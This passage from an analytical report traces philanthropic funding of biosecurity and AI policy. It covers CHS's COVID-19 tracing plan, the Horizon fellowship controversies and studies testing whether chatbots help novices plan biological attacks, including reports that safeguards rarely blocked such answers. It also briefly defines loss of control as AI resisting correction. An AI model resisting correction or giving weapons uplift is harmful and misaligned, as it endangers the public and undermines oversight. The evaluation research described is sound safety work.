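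The centre's most concrete early proposal was for contact tracing, which means finding everyone an infected person may have infected. In April 2020, Watson, Cicero and colleagues (2020) worked with the association that represents state health officials to write *A National Plan to Enable Comprehensive COVID-19 Case Finding and Contact Tracing*, which called for about 100,000 extra tracers and $3.6 billion from Congress. They estimated the workforce by scaling other places' efforts to the US population. New Zealand's approach implied 13,000 tracers, Massachusetts's about 50,000 and Wuhan's more than 265,000. They chose a starting figure well above Massachusetts's because the virus had already spread widely and tests were scarce.

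Their plan is also evidence about the shared-systems argument. American health departments already traced contacts for tuberculosis and syphilis, so the system that COVID-19 required already existed. But tracers usually have weeks to find people exposed to those diseases, whereas people can pass on COVID-19 before they feel ill. If each case infects three others, one case becomes more than 59,000 in ten rounds. Monitoring nearly 30,000 travellers during the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic had already stretched many departments to their limit. They had since been asked to do much more, though they had not recovered from earlier cuts. Federal preparedness funding had fallen by 28% over 15 years, and public health agencies had lost 50,000 jobs because of the 2008 recession.

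So the ordinary system was the right kind but far too small. A defender of the health-security model can fairly reply that CHS had been asking for more capacity all along, and that three years of private funding could hardly reverse 15 years of cuts. Even so, the argument that ordinary preparedness also protects against catastrophe holds only if somebody pays for enough of it.

Congress did spend heavily during the emergency. CDC's *COVID-19* (2020) reports that by 22 June the agency had awarded or committed $12.1 billion to states and other jurisdictions. Of this, $10.25 billion came from a relief law that Congress passed two weeks after CHS published its plan. The timing is consistent with CHS having had some influence, but Congress had many other reasons to act, and the money also paid for much besides tracing. The effect of Inglesby's time at the White House is also hard to assess. Becker's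 Hospital Review's *White House selects Johns Hopkins epidemiologist as COVID-19 testing director* reports that when the administration announced his appointment as testing coordinator in January 2022, it said the country's monthly testing capacity had already grown from 50 million in September to 300 million.

Money to prepare for the next pandemic was harder to get. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, treatments, early warning and other defences. One aim was to have a vaccine ready within about 100 days of identifying a new threat, much like the first goal CHS had presented after its Clade X exercise. Congress never provided anything near $65 billion, even though the pandemic had killed more than 600,000 Americans, people from the health-security field had reached senior posts, and the government's plans resembled their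 advice. Funders should therefore be cautious about treating access to officials as a sign that spending will follow.

### Event 201 and the conspiracy theories

The pandemic also brought the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS) unwanted attention. By late January 2020, people were asking whether Event 201, an exercise it had held three months earlier about a fictional coronavirus, had predicted the outbreak in China. In its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), CHS replied that the exercise had not been a prediction, that the real virus differed from the modelled one, and that CHS was not now forecasting 65 million deaths, the exercise's toll.

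Despite the denial, one of the *Plandemic* videos presented Event 201 as evidence that the pandemic was planned. According to Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. repeated a version of the claim in a December 2021 interview, casting the exercise as a sign of foreknowledge. In 2025 he became US health secretary, in charge of the department that health-security groups most need to persuade.

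Bill Gates was a common target of conspiracy theories about the pandemic. *COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter* lists pandemic simulations held in 2019 among the possible origins of the belief that Gates had helped create the virus in order to implant microchips in people. The Gates Foundation had co-hosted one of those simulations, Event 201.

Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* calls the exercise's timing neither simple coincidence nor conspiracy. Coronaviruses had already caused SARS and MERS, so they were an obvious choice for a realistic scenario, and a realistic scenario will sometimes resemble the next real event. CHS could have avoided the conspiracy theories only by making its exercises less realistic or less public, and either would have made them less useful. Nobody has measured how much the theories harmed trust in public health, but if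 Bollyky and colleagues are right about the importance of trust, any assessment of such exercises should include that harm.

### A plan for the worst case

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, co-author of the 2017 paper on extinction risk, now leads the funder's biosecurity programme. In August 2025 he described its new strategy to Wiblin. He estimated a 1% to 3% chance that a biological catastrophe would cause human extinction within our lifetimes, and thought that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases.

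He starts with the high cost of conventional defences. After September 2001 the US government bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for over $1 billion. A research team later made horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000. On those figures the defender spends 10,000 times as much as the attacker. Even a vaccine that met the 100-day target would come too late for a fast-spreading pathogen, and an attacker might design the pathogen to evade the immune system.

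Snyder-Beattie argued that defenders nonetheless have a basic physical advantage. Microbes can't pass through walls or good filters, and heat, ultraviolet light and common chemicals destroy them. He imagined ten people in ten connected boxes, with an attacker who infects the first. The defender may be unable to save that person but can protect the other nine with a barrier. Such barriers work even when no one knows which pathogen is spreading, so people can prepare them in advance.

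The plan has four parts, which he calls pillars:

1. Protective equipment, mainly elastomeric respirators. These are rubber-like masks with replaceable filters that let through about a hundredth of the particles in the air. If both people in an encounter wear one, the protection multiplies to a factor of 10,000.
2. Protected buildings, because people have to take their masks off somewhere. Propylene glycol, the chemical in stage fog, kills airborne microbes, and fans that push air through improvised filters can keep contaminated air out of a home.
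3. Early detection. Laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in samples such as sewage, so that they could notice an unfamiliar pathogen without knowing what to look for. This matters most for infections that spread for a long time before anyone falls ill, as HIV did.
4. Medical countermeasures, which would eventually end the crisis. The other three parts are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until scientists develop them.

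The programme also supports far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light for disinfecting shared spaces.

The respirators show why Snyder-Beattie thinks much of this could go ahead without governments. They last 20 years in storage, and he hoped to get the price down to $10 or less each. At $10, respirators for 30 million essential workers would cost $300 million, which a group of philanthropists could pay, though it is more than the roughly $260 million Coefficient Giving reports having spent on biosecurity in total. Respirators for all 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over their shelf life. He compared this with the roughly $10 billion a year the United States spends on missile defence, and thought any rational national security official should want the stockpile.

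The respirator stockpile reflects a different theory of influence from the 2017 CHS grant. Open Philanthropy had funded CHS partly because a small donor could improve how the government spent its billions. The stockpile would protect some people even if the government ignored every recommendation, which is appealing after the experience of 2021.

The independence is only partial, though. Philanthropists might equip essential workers, but equipping everyone would take a government. Sewage monitoring needs the cooperation of sewer utilities, and it saves lives only if someone acts on a warning. New medicines need regulators, factories and clinics. Much of the plan had also not yet been carried out. Snyder-Beattie was still looking for someone to lead the respirator organisation and for researchers to test the methods of protecting buildings. He also conceded that health workers dislike elastomeric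 masks because the masks look frightening and make it harder to talk.

### How much general capacity the worst case needs

Christian Ruhl, who led work on catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, argued against relying on ordinary health security. In *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks*, which announces his guide for donors, Founders Pledge complains that governments spend billions on health security but that most of the money does not target the most extreme pandemics. A former senior American official told Ruhl that work on those scenarios would not get funded without philanthropists. Gregory Lewis had made a similar complaint in his guide for 80,000 Hours. These criticisms are not wholly independent of the funder's view, since Snyder-Beattie reviewed Ruhl's guide and Ruhl has since joined Snyder-Beattie's team.

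Mirror bacteria are the clearest example of what Ruhl had in mind. The large molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, and all known organisms use the same one. Scientists had begun to consider building a bacterium from the opposite form. The immune systems of people and many animals and plants might fail to recognise it. Snyder-Beattie estimated a 10% to 80% chance of catastrophe if someone released one. The bacteria could persist in soil and infect people from there, so contact tracing would achieve little. Antibiotics might help, but he estimated that all American production, including for farms, would cover only about a tenth of the population.

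The shared-systems argument largely fails for a threat like this, and the best defence is for nobody to build the organism. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an Open Philanthropy grantee, worked with more than 30 scientists on a public warning in the journal *Science*. Health departments would not have budgeted for that work.

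The argument is stronger for an engineered virus that spreads from person to person. The four-part plan also relies on shared systems, since respirators and clean air would help in an influenza season as well as in a catastrophe. But it starts from the worst case and gets some ordinary benefit as a by-product, while the 2017 grant paid for ordinary preparedness in the hope that it would also help in the worst case. The plan's approach makes it easier to see whether money is going towards reducing catastrophic risk.

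It still needs people and institutions to deliver the masks, keep hospitals open and persuade a frightened public to follow advice, and COVID-19 suggests that countries differ greatly in their ability to do this. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) account for this in *Biosecurity Strategy*, a plan for BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people to work on AI and biological risks. They draw on the four pillars but add two "enabling layers", one for policy and regulation and one for training people. As an example of neglect, they note that the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention has four staff and a yearly budget of $2.2 million.

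The funder has not presented COVID-19 as the reason for its change of emphasis. In its account of the programme, Coefficient Giving cites the pandemic's enormous toll, then calls it "far from a worst-case scenario" and turns to advances in biotechnology and AI. Snyder-Beattie gave similar reasons, and said progress in AI was possibly part of why he wanted the plan in place within about two and a half years. Claire Zabel's 2017 ranking of the risks shows that the emphasis on technology also predates the pandemic. The disappointing response to COVID-19 may well have made a plan that relied less on governments more attractive, but that is an inference.

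The funder has also continued to support think tanks. Berger's account of 2024 includes grants to them for work on preventing and mitigating pandemics, alongside research on catastrophic risks. Support for CHS has shrunk, and its 2023 general grant from Open Philanthropy ends in 2026. The centre still selected a 2026 class for its biosecurity fellowship.

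## 2021–2026: Fellowships that place AI and biosecurity staff in Washington

In 2021 Open Philanthropy began recruiting for AI and biosecurity through a single programme, the Technology Policy Fellowship. Unlike CHS's part-time fellowship, it placed fellows full-time in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks, and covered their pay. It was for people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and Open Philanthropy expected most of them to be new to policy work.

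### One programme for two fields

Open Philanthropy's call for applications, which closed in September 2021, described three stages. Fellows bound for think tanks or the executive branch trained for eight weeks, mostly online, for about seven hours a week. Those bound for Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks with a partner organisation. All fellows then looked for a host. Open Philanthropy offered coaching and introductions, but fellows had to win the posts themselves, and anyone without one after two months (three weeks for Congress) would leave the programme. Placements lasted a year, or six months for junior fellows at think tanks, with a possible second term. Fellows received their salaries either as a scholarship from Open Philanthropy or through a think tank or partner, with extra money for health care and relocation.

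The first class, which Open Philanthropy announced in 2022, had 15 members:

| Track | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | 7: Brookings Institution (2), Carnegie Endowment (2), Center for Strategic and International Studies, CSET, Center for Democracy and Technology | 3: CHS (2), Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Executive branch | 1: Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 2: Department of Defense, Department of Health and Human Services |
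| Congress | 2: Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee | None |

The programme cost $2,869,940, according to Open Philanthropy, or about $191,000 per fellow. That is roughly six times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend per person on CHS's fellowship, presumably because the programme included full-time salaries.

All three biosecurity fellows at think tanks went to organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported. Jassi Pannu, a doctor who went to CHS, was also in CHS's leadership fellowship that year and had consulted for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, another grantee. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, the other fellow at CHS, had worked at Georgetown's health-security centre, also a grantee. The earlier health-security grants had helped sustain places where such people could work. Most of the AI fellows at think tanks went to large institutes covering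 many subjects.

### Where the design came from

In a footnote to the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy named three "partly analogous" programmes. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress and federal agencies for about 50 years, TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, and the Scoville Fellowship sends recent graduates to peace and security organisations in Washington. Open Philanthropy did not mention CHS's fellowship, which it had been funding for nearly five years. In another footnote, it acknowledged some overlap with its earlier support for individuals in biosecurity and AI policy, but said the new programme would fund a narrower range of activities and add professional development.

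The documented borrowing was from three named precedents outside both the biosecurity and AI programmes, not from biosecurity to AI. The earlier support for individuals already covered both fields.

Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the fellowship, traced the idea to AI policy. He had a doctorate in political science, had worked briefly for OpenAI as a contractor and was part of the team that launched CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled recruiting for CSET in 2019 and meeting people who understood the technology very well but had no policy experience. He said that hiring them was risky and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He knew of few programmes that could prepare technologists for policy work.

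On this account, a solution to a hiring problem in AI policy was extended to biosecurity staff, whereas the template hypothesis predicts the reverse. The shared programme still shows that by 2021 Open Philanthropy thought both fields needed the same kind of help. Paying for talent is one of the five parts of the health-security model, but it is also one of the most common things foundations do.

The placements also resembled the model in that much of the fellows' work was ordinary policy work. Zwetsloot's examples included checking AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa. One fellow helped run the health department's programme of free COVID-19 tests and masks. But hosts and fellows chose the work together, and nobody reserved a share of it for catastrophic risk, whereas CHS had done so in 2017.

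### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and did not yet have a legal entity, so Open Philanthropy incubated the project for one cycle. In 2022 he co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service to take over the project. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon launch grants, and Zwetsloot said the plan had always been for Open Philanthropy to become one of several funders. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation.

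The fellowship has since grown. The 2025 class had 27 members, which Horizon called its largest yet, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni when it announced its 2027 class, according to the announcement reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Base pay is $78,000 for junior fellows and $130,000 for fellows, up from $70,000 and $105,000 in 2023. A new senior grade, typically for people with at least 12 years' experience, starts at $190,000. Horizon also runs a faster scheme that sends experienced professionals into the executive branch to work on AI.

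Horizon reports that nearly all fellows find a host and that over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation written when there had been just over 50 fellows, put both figures at 100%. But it said it was too early to know how much the fellowship had changed anyone's career. Applicants already want policy jobs, and some would have found them without the fellowship.

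TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows (27%) have become full-time congressional staff. Horizon's figure also covers agencies and other policy jobs, so the gap is weak evidence of which programme works better.

### What Politico found in 2023

The fellowship became controversial in October 2023, when Congress was considering its first major AI bills. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the main allies of majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at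 the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on two congressional committees, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET.

Bordelon had good evidence for these placements, much of it from Horizon's own website, but less evidence that the fellows were shaping policy. He wrote that they appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills, and quoted an Open Philanthropy page that listed "drafting legislation" among their activities. The 2021 call uses the same phrase in a general description of work in a congressional office. He also had photographs of at least two fellows at a closed Senate meeting on AI, but these don't show what the fellows contributed.

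The offices that answered him described modest roles for their fellows. Young's fellow worked mainly on a biotechnology commission and had "limited involvement" in AI. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Offices have an obvious reason to play down outside help. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the senator's plan to license advanced AI.

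Bordelon's clearest example of someone promoting a policy was Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher rather than a congressional fellow. In April 2023, Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. That month, RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for AI research. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions.

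Four days after Bordelon's investigation appeared, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that the investigation had revealed Open Philanthropy "covertly wielding influence". Bordelon had documented jobs and inferred influence from them, but Lazzaro presented that inference as a finding. "Covertly" is also a strange word for appointments that Horizon had announced online, although some of Bordelon's sources thought the money behind them was hard to see.

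### The conflict-of-interest complaint

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where the money came from, and he wanted full disclosure.

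Open Philanthropy, a charity, had close ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would promote a licensing system that only a few large companies could afford, and would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

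Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the OpenAI grant bought no shares and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the leading companies and spare smaller ones. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not pursue particular policy goals or steer fellows to particular offices. He told the Chronicle that Horizon turns away donors who seem to want the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

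These replies deal fairly well with the suspicion that someone hoped to profit, but not with Stretton's objection, which applies to any funder with policy aims. Open Philanthropy had described managing the long-term impacts of AI and biotechnology as one of its top priorities in its call. Horizon can stop a donor from dictating a fellow's advice, but a donor who pays for AI specialists has already influenced which subjects an office has time for.

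Selection raises a similar problem. Both organisations told Bordelon that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But he found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. Both statements can be sincere, but even without screening, an advertisement about long-term impacts will mostly attract people who already worry about them.

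*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), published that December, showed that outside funding of congressional AI staff extended well beyond Horizon. AAAS had quickly assembled six AI fellows for Senate offices at the suggestion of Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, and Horizon added $150,000. AAAS said the companies had no say in the fellows' selection or placement. Stretton objected again, and the companies' commercial interest was much more direct than Open Philanthropy's.

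Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, said his organisation had stopped taking corporate money. He also treated it as "a red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy named TechCongress as a precedent for Horizon, but Horizon recruits specialists in particular technologies, which TechCongress had deliberately avoided doing. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $240,000 that Horizon has since given to TechCongress.

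### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* shifted the argument to export controls on advanced chips. It had somewhat better evidence of fellows' policy work than Bordelon did. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls", and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

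A fellow who supports export controls while working for a committee that wants them may just be doing the job. Horizon said again that it took no policy positions and that hosts directed the fellows' work. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That split is hard to reconcile with a partisan plan, though a funder could pursue export controls through either party. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism. The article took its conflict-of-interest criticism from a remark Stretton made in 2023.

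Horizon also told the Examiner that its "many donors" spanned the ideological spectrum. Its early supporters included both the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and Open Philanthropy. But Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures contributed $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first independent year. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, where individuals recommend grants but the public filing names only the manager. These records aren't enough to confirm or refute Horizon's description of its donors, but the disclosure that Skaggs asked for would easily settle the matter.

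By then the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, and interprets the campaign as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Examiner the same month, covers the backers of organisations that warn about AI's harms.

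In 2023, Raji and other early critics had worried that new rules would protect the leading AI companies and neglect present harms, whereas the administration's officials feared any AI rules. Horizon still kept its access to government, and its 2026 announcement lists the Department of War among the places where former fellows now work.

### Why AI placements drew scrutiny

The timing explains some of this. Bordelon wrote when Congress had passed few AI laws and was considering several competing proposals, so one knowledgeable person in the right office might have influenced legislation. Open Philanthropy also had ties to companies that those proposals would regulate. Specialists disagreed about which dangers mattered, so choosing experts could look like choosing policy. Open Philanthropy was itself unsure which AI policies would help, so it had no agreed goal to cite.

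The form of the support also mattered. CHS fellows keep their existing employers, whereas a Horizon fellow in the Senate works for a senator with funding from an outside organisation. That difference is unrelated to AI and applies equally to Horizon's biosecurity fellows. Bordelon included Young's biosecurity fellow in his account of the network, along with a $10 million grant to RAND for biosecurity research. The criticism therefore extended to biosecurity placements, and the dispute over Horizon does not show that the older health-security programmes went unchallenged.

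Congress also depends more on outsiders for technology than for health. Moore said health care was already decently represented among congressional staff. He blamed the shortage of technology expertise on the 1995 closure of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and said tight staff budgets had made the shortage worse. Just under a third of TechCongress fellows were able to stay in Congress, though two thirds wanted to. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that fellows who leave after a year or two can't build lasting expertise. Zwetsloot agreed that the government needed permanent staff and hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary.

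Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is …*, found that as of October 2026 apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was hiring the first such employee for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

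## 2023–2026: AI-assisted biological attack as the case that joins the two fields

In 2023, as Congress weighed its first major AI bills, the danger that someone might use a chatbot to help make a biological weapon was easier to explain in a Senate office than the other dangers of AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised this danger with a Senate subcommittee in July. In October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most advanced AI systems to test whether people could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results to the government.

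Security officials already knew how to discuss a threat like this. It has a human attacker, whose motives and purchases the police can investigate. The harm is a deliberate epidemic, and CHS had been rehearsing responses to one with officials since 2001. Several agencies already had relevant duties. Edward You, a former FBI agent, gives an example in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026). By 2008 companies were selling made-to-order DNA, and officials worried that a customer might order a dangerous pathogen's genes. The FBI helped the health department write voluntary guidance, which the government issued in 2010, asking suppliers to check both the order and the customer. Anyone worried about AI could ask the government to strengthen these checks without inventing a new field of policy.

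Researchers could also measure the danger as uplift, the extra ability an AI model gives someone attempting a harmful task, compared with other sources. If 5 people in 100 complete a task with a search engine, and 10 in 100 complete it with a search engine and a model, the model has doubled the success rate. Without the first group, researchers couldn't tell how many of the 10 would have succeeded anyway.

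Loss of control, the fear that advanced AI systems might act against people's wishes and resist correction, had few of these advantages. It involved no human attacker and had no clear precedent, no agency was responsible for it, and researchers had no comparably simple experiment to study it.

### Two early tests

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named several candidate pathogens and outlined how a person might obtain one, and safeguards rarely blocked these answers. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified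 them. They acknowledged that the chatbots of 2023 couldn't reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process.

The exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show uplift over the search engines that participants could also use on their own devices. Soice and colleagues called it a "qualitative classroom exercise" and said they had published because the results worried them. They proposed that outside experts evaluate models before release, that developers remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and that suppliers screen all made-to-order DNA. The senior author, Kevin Esvelt, was affiliated with two organisations working on such safeguards, SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation, so he had probably favoured some of these remedies beforehand.

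*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a more careful study from the RAND Corporation. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan, and nobody did any laboratory work. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility.

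Mouton and colleagues calculated a plan's viability by multiplying its biology and operations scores and taking the square root, so a plan with a very low score on either one scored badly overall. For example, a team that got 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations had a viability of about 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have given 2.88.

No plan was good enough to work, and teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64).

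The sample was small, though. The four internet-only teams scored from 2.99 to 4.32, a range six times the measured difference, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. One of the models also refused many detailed questions. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with other mixtures of skills, and a team experienced with language models scored highest of all. But that team owed its success mainly to reading scientific papers, and fewer experts scored its plan. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a model.

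RAND stated in its press release that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the result, because the study had tested only the writing of plans. Mouton and colleagues were more cautious in the report, writing that they had not measured how far the models of summer 2023 fell short of being useful, and that the answer could change.

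### The complaint about evidence and money

By late 2023 critics were attacking the case for biological risk from AI. Deborah Raji, who had also criticised Open Philanthropy's network of AI fellows, told Politico that people could find the material with a search engine. Mouton and colleagues cited her remark and noted that one of their own teams had said something similar. Critics online added that the papers behind calls for restrictions on AI models were weak and lacked an internet-only comparison, and that many came from groups funded by Open Philanthropy. If so, a reader who treated each paper as independent confirmation would overestimate the evidence.

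The first two complaints are fair criticisms of the MIT exercise, as its organisers largely admitted. They fit RAND's study less well because it had an internet-only group and its result gave little support to people who wanted restrictions.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy addressed the complaint about funding. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the funder deliberately supports experts who disagree with it and with each other. As an example, they cited two studies by groups it had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while the RAND study found no substantial increase in risk. They wrote that the two "point in opposite directions", though under somewhat different conditions. Open Philanthropy had also given the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that challenged its thinking on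 AI risk.

RAND published a result that was at least inconvenient for Open Philanthropy, which was worried about AI-assisted biological attacks and was giving RAND millions of dollars. This is a good reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy paid for a conclusion.

But the studies disagree less than they appear to, because a chatbot can give a student alarming information, as at MIT, and still add nothing to what a search engine would provide, as at RAND. The reply also doesn't address the funder's choice of question. A funder that pays several groups to study biological attacks can raise the subject's profile whatever they find, and a null result can lead to more research as readily as a positive one. Mouton and colleagues, for example, recommended continued monitoring and larger tests. The reply doesn't strengthen the early evidence either. That required better experiments, and other funders,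 including AI companies, paid for some of them.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest of these experiments in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual misuse filters. For eight weeks the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled work with a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

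The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference on this measure.

Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They then used a statistical model to pool results across all five tasks, and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI access could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step.

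Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By the eighth week, those with models thought less of them than they had in the second, while those without had become more convinced that a model would have helped.

The result seemed to support a common view that the real barrier to biological weapons is tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged this view in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, which required people to choose the right materials before doing any hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but many had requested correct and incorrect materials together, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the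 right materials and the right method, and 12 succeeded.

The original count was 12 successes among 56 people, or 21%, which suggests that most failed at the bench. The new count is 12 of 29, or 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues attributed much of the difference to bad advice from the models, and reported that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They conceded that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 may also have been more capable already. Even so, the reanalysis makes the 2025 result a poor guide to what a novice could do with a newer model.

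### Experts, examinations and what developers say

Models help novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet but no AI had answered four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three. About 90% of participants said safeguards caused them little difficulty.

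The study had 57 participants, ten of whom did all the multiple-choice and written work. But the effect was large, and it is consistent with results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. In 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on that test, even on questions within their own specialities. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

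Two company studies came to more reassuring conclusions. One of them, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), reported an Amazon trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. Some participants planned with a model from the start, some planned without one, and some wrote a plan alone and then revised it with a model, which separated help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

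The AI company Reflection ran a much smaller trial before releasing its Beam model. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to write a plan with either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither gave material uplift, while acknowledging the small sample, an outlier and the lack of any laboratory work. That conclusion goes further than the design allows, because the trial had no group working without a model. The comparison could show whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from Kimi K3, but not whether either model helped the novices.

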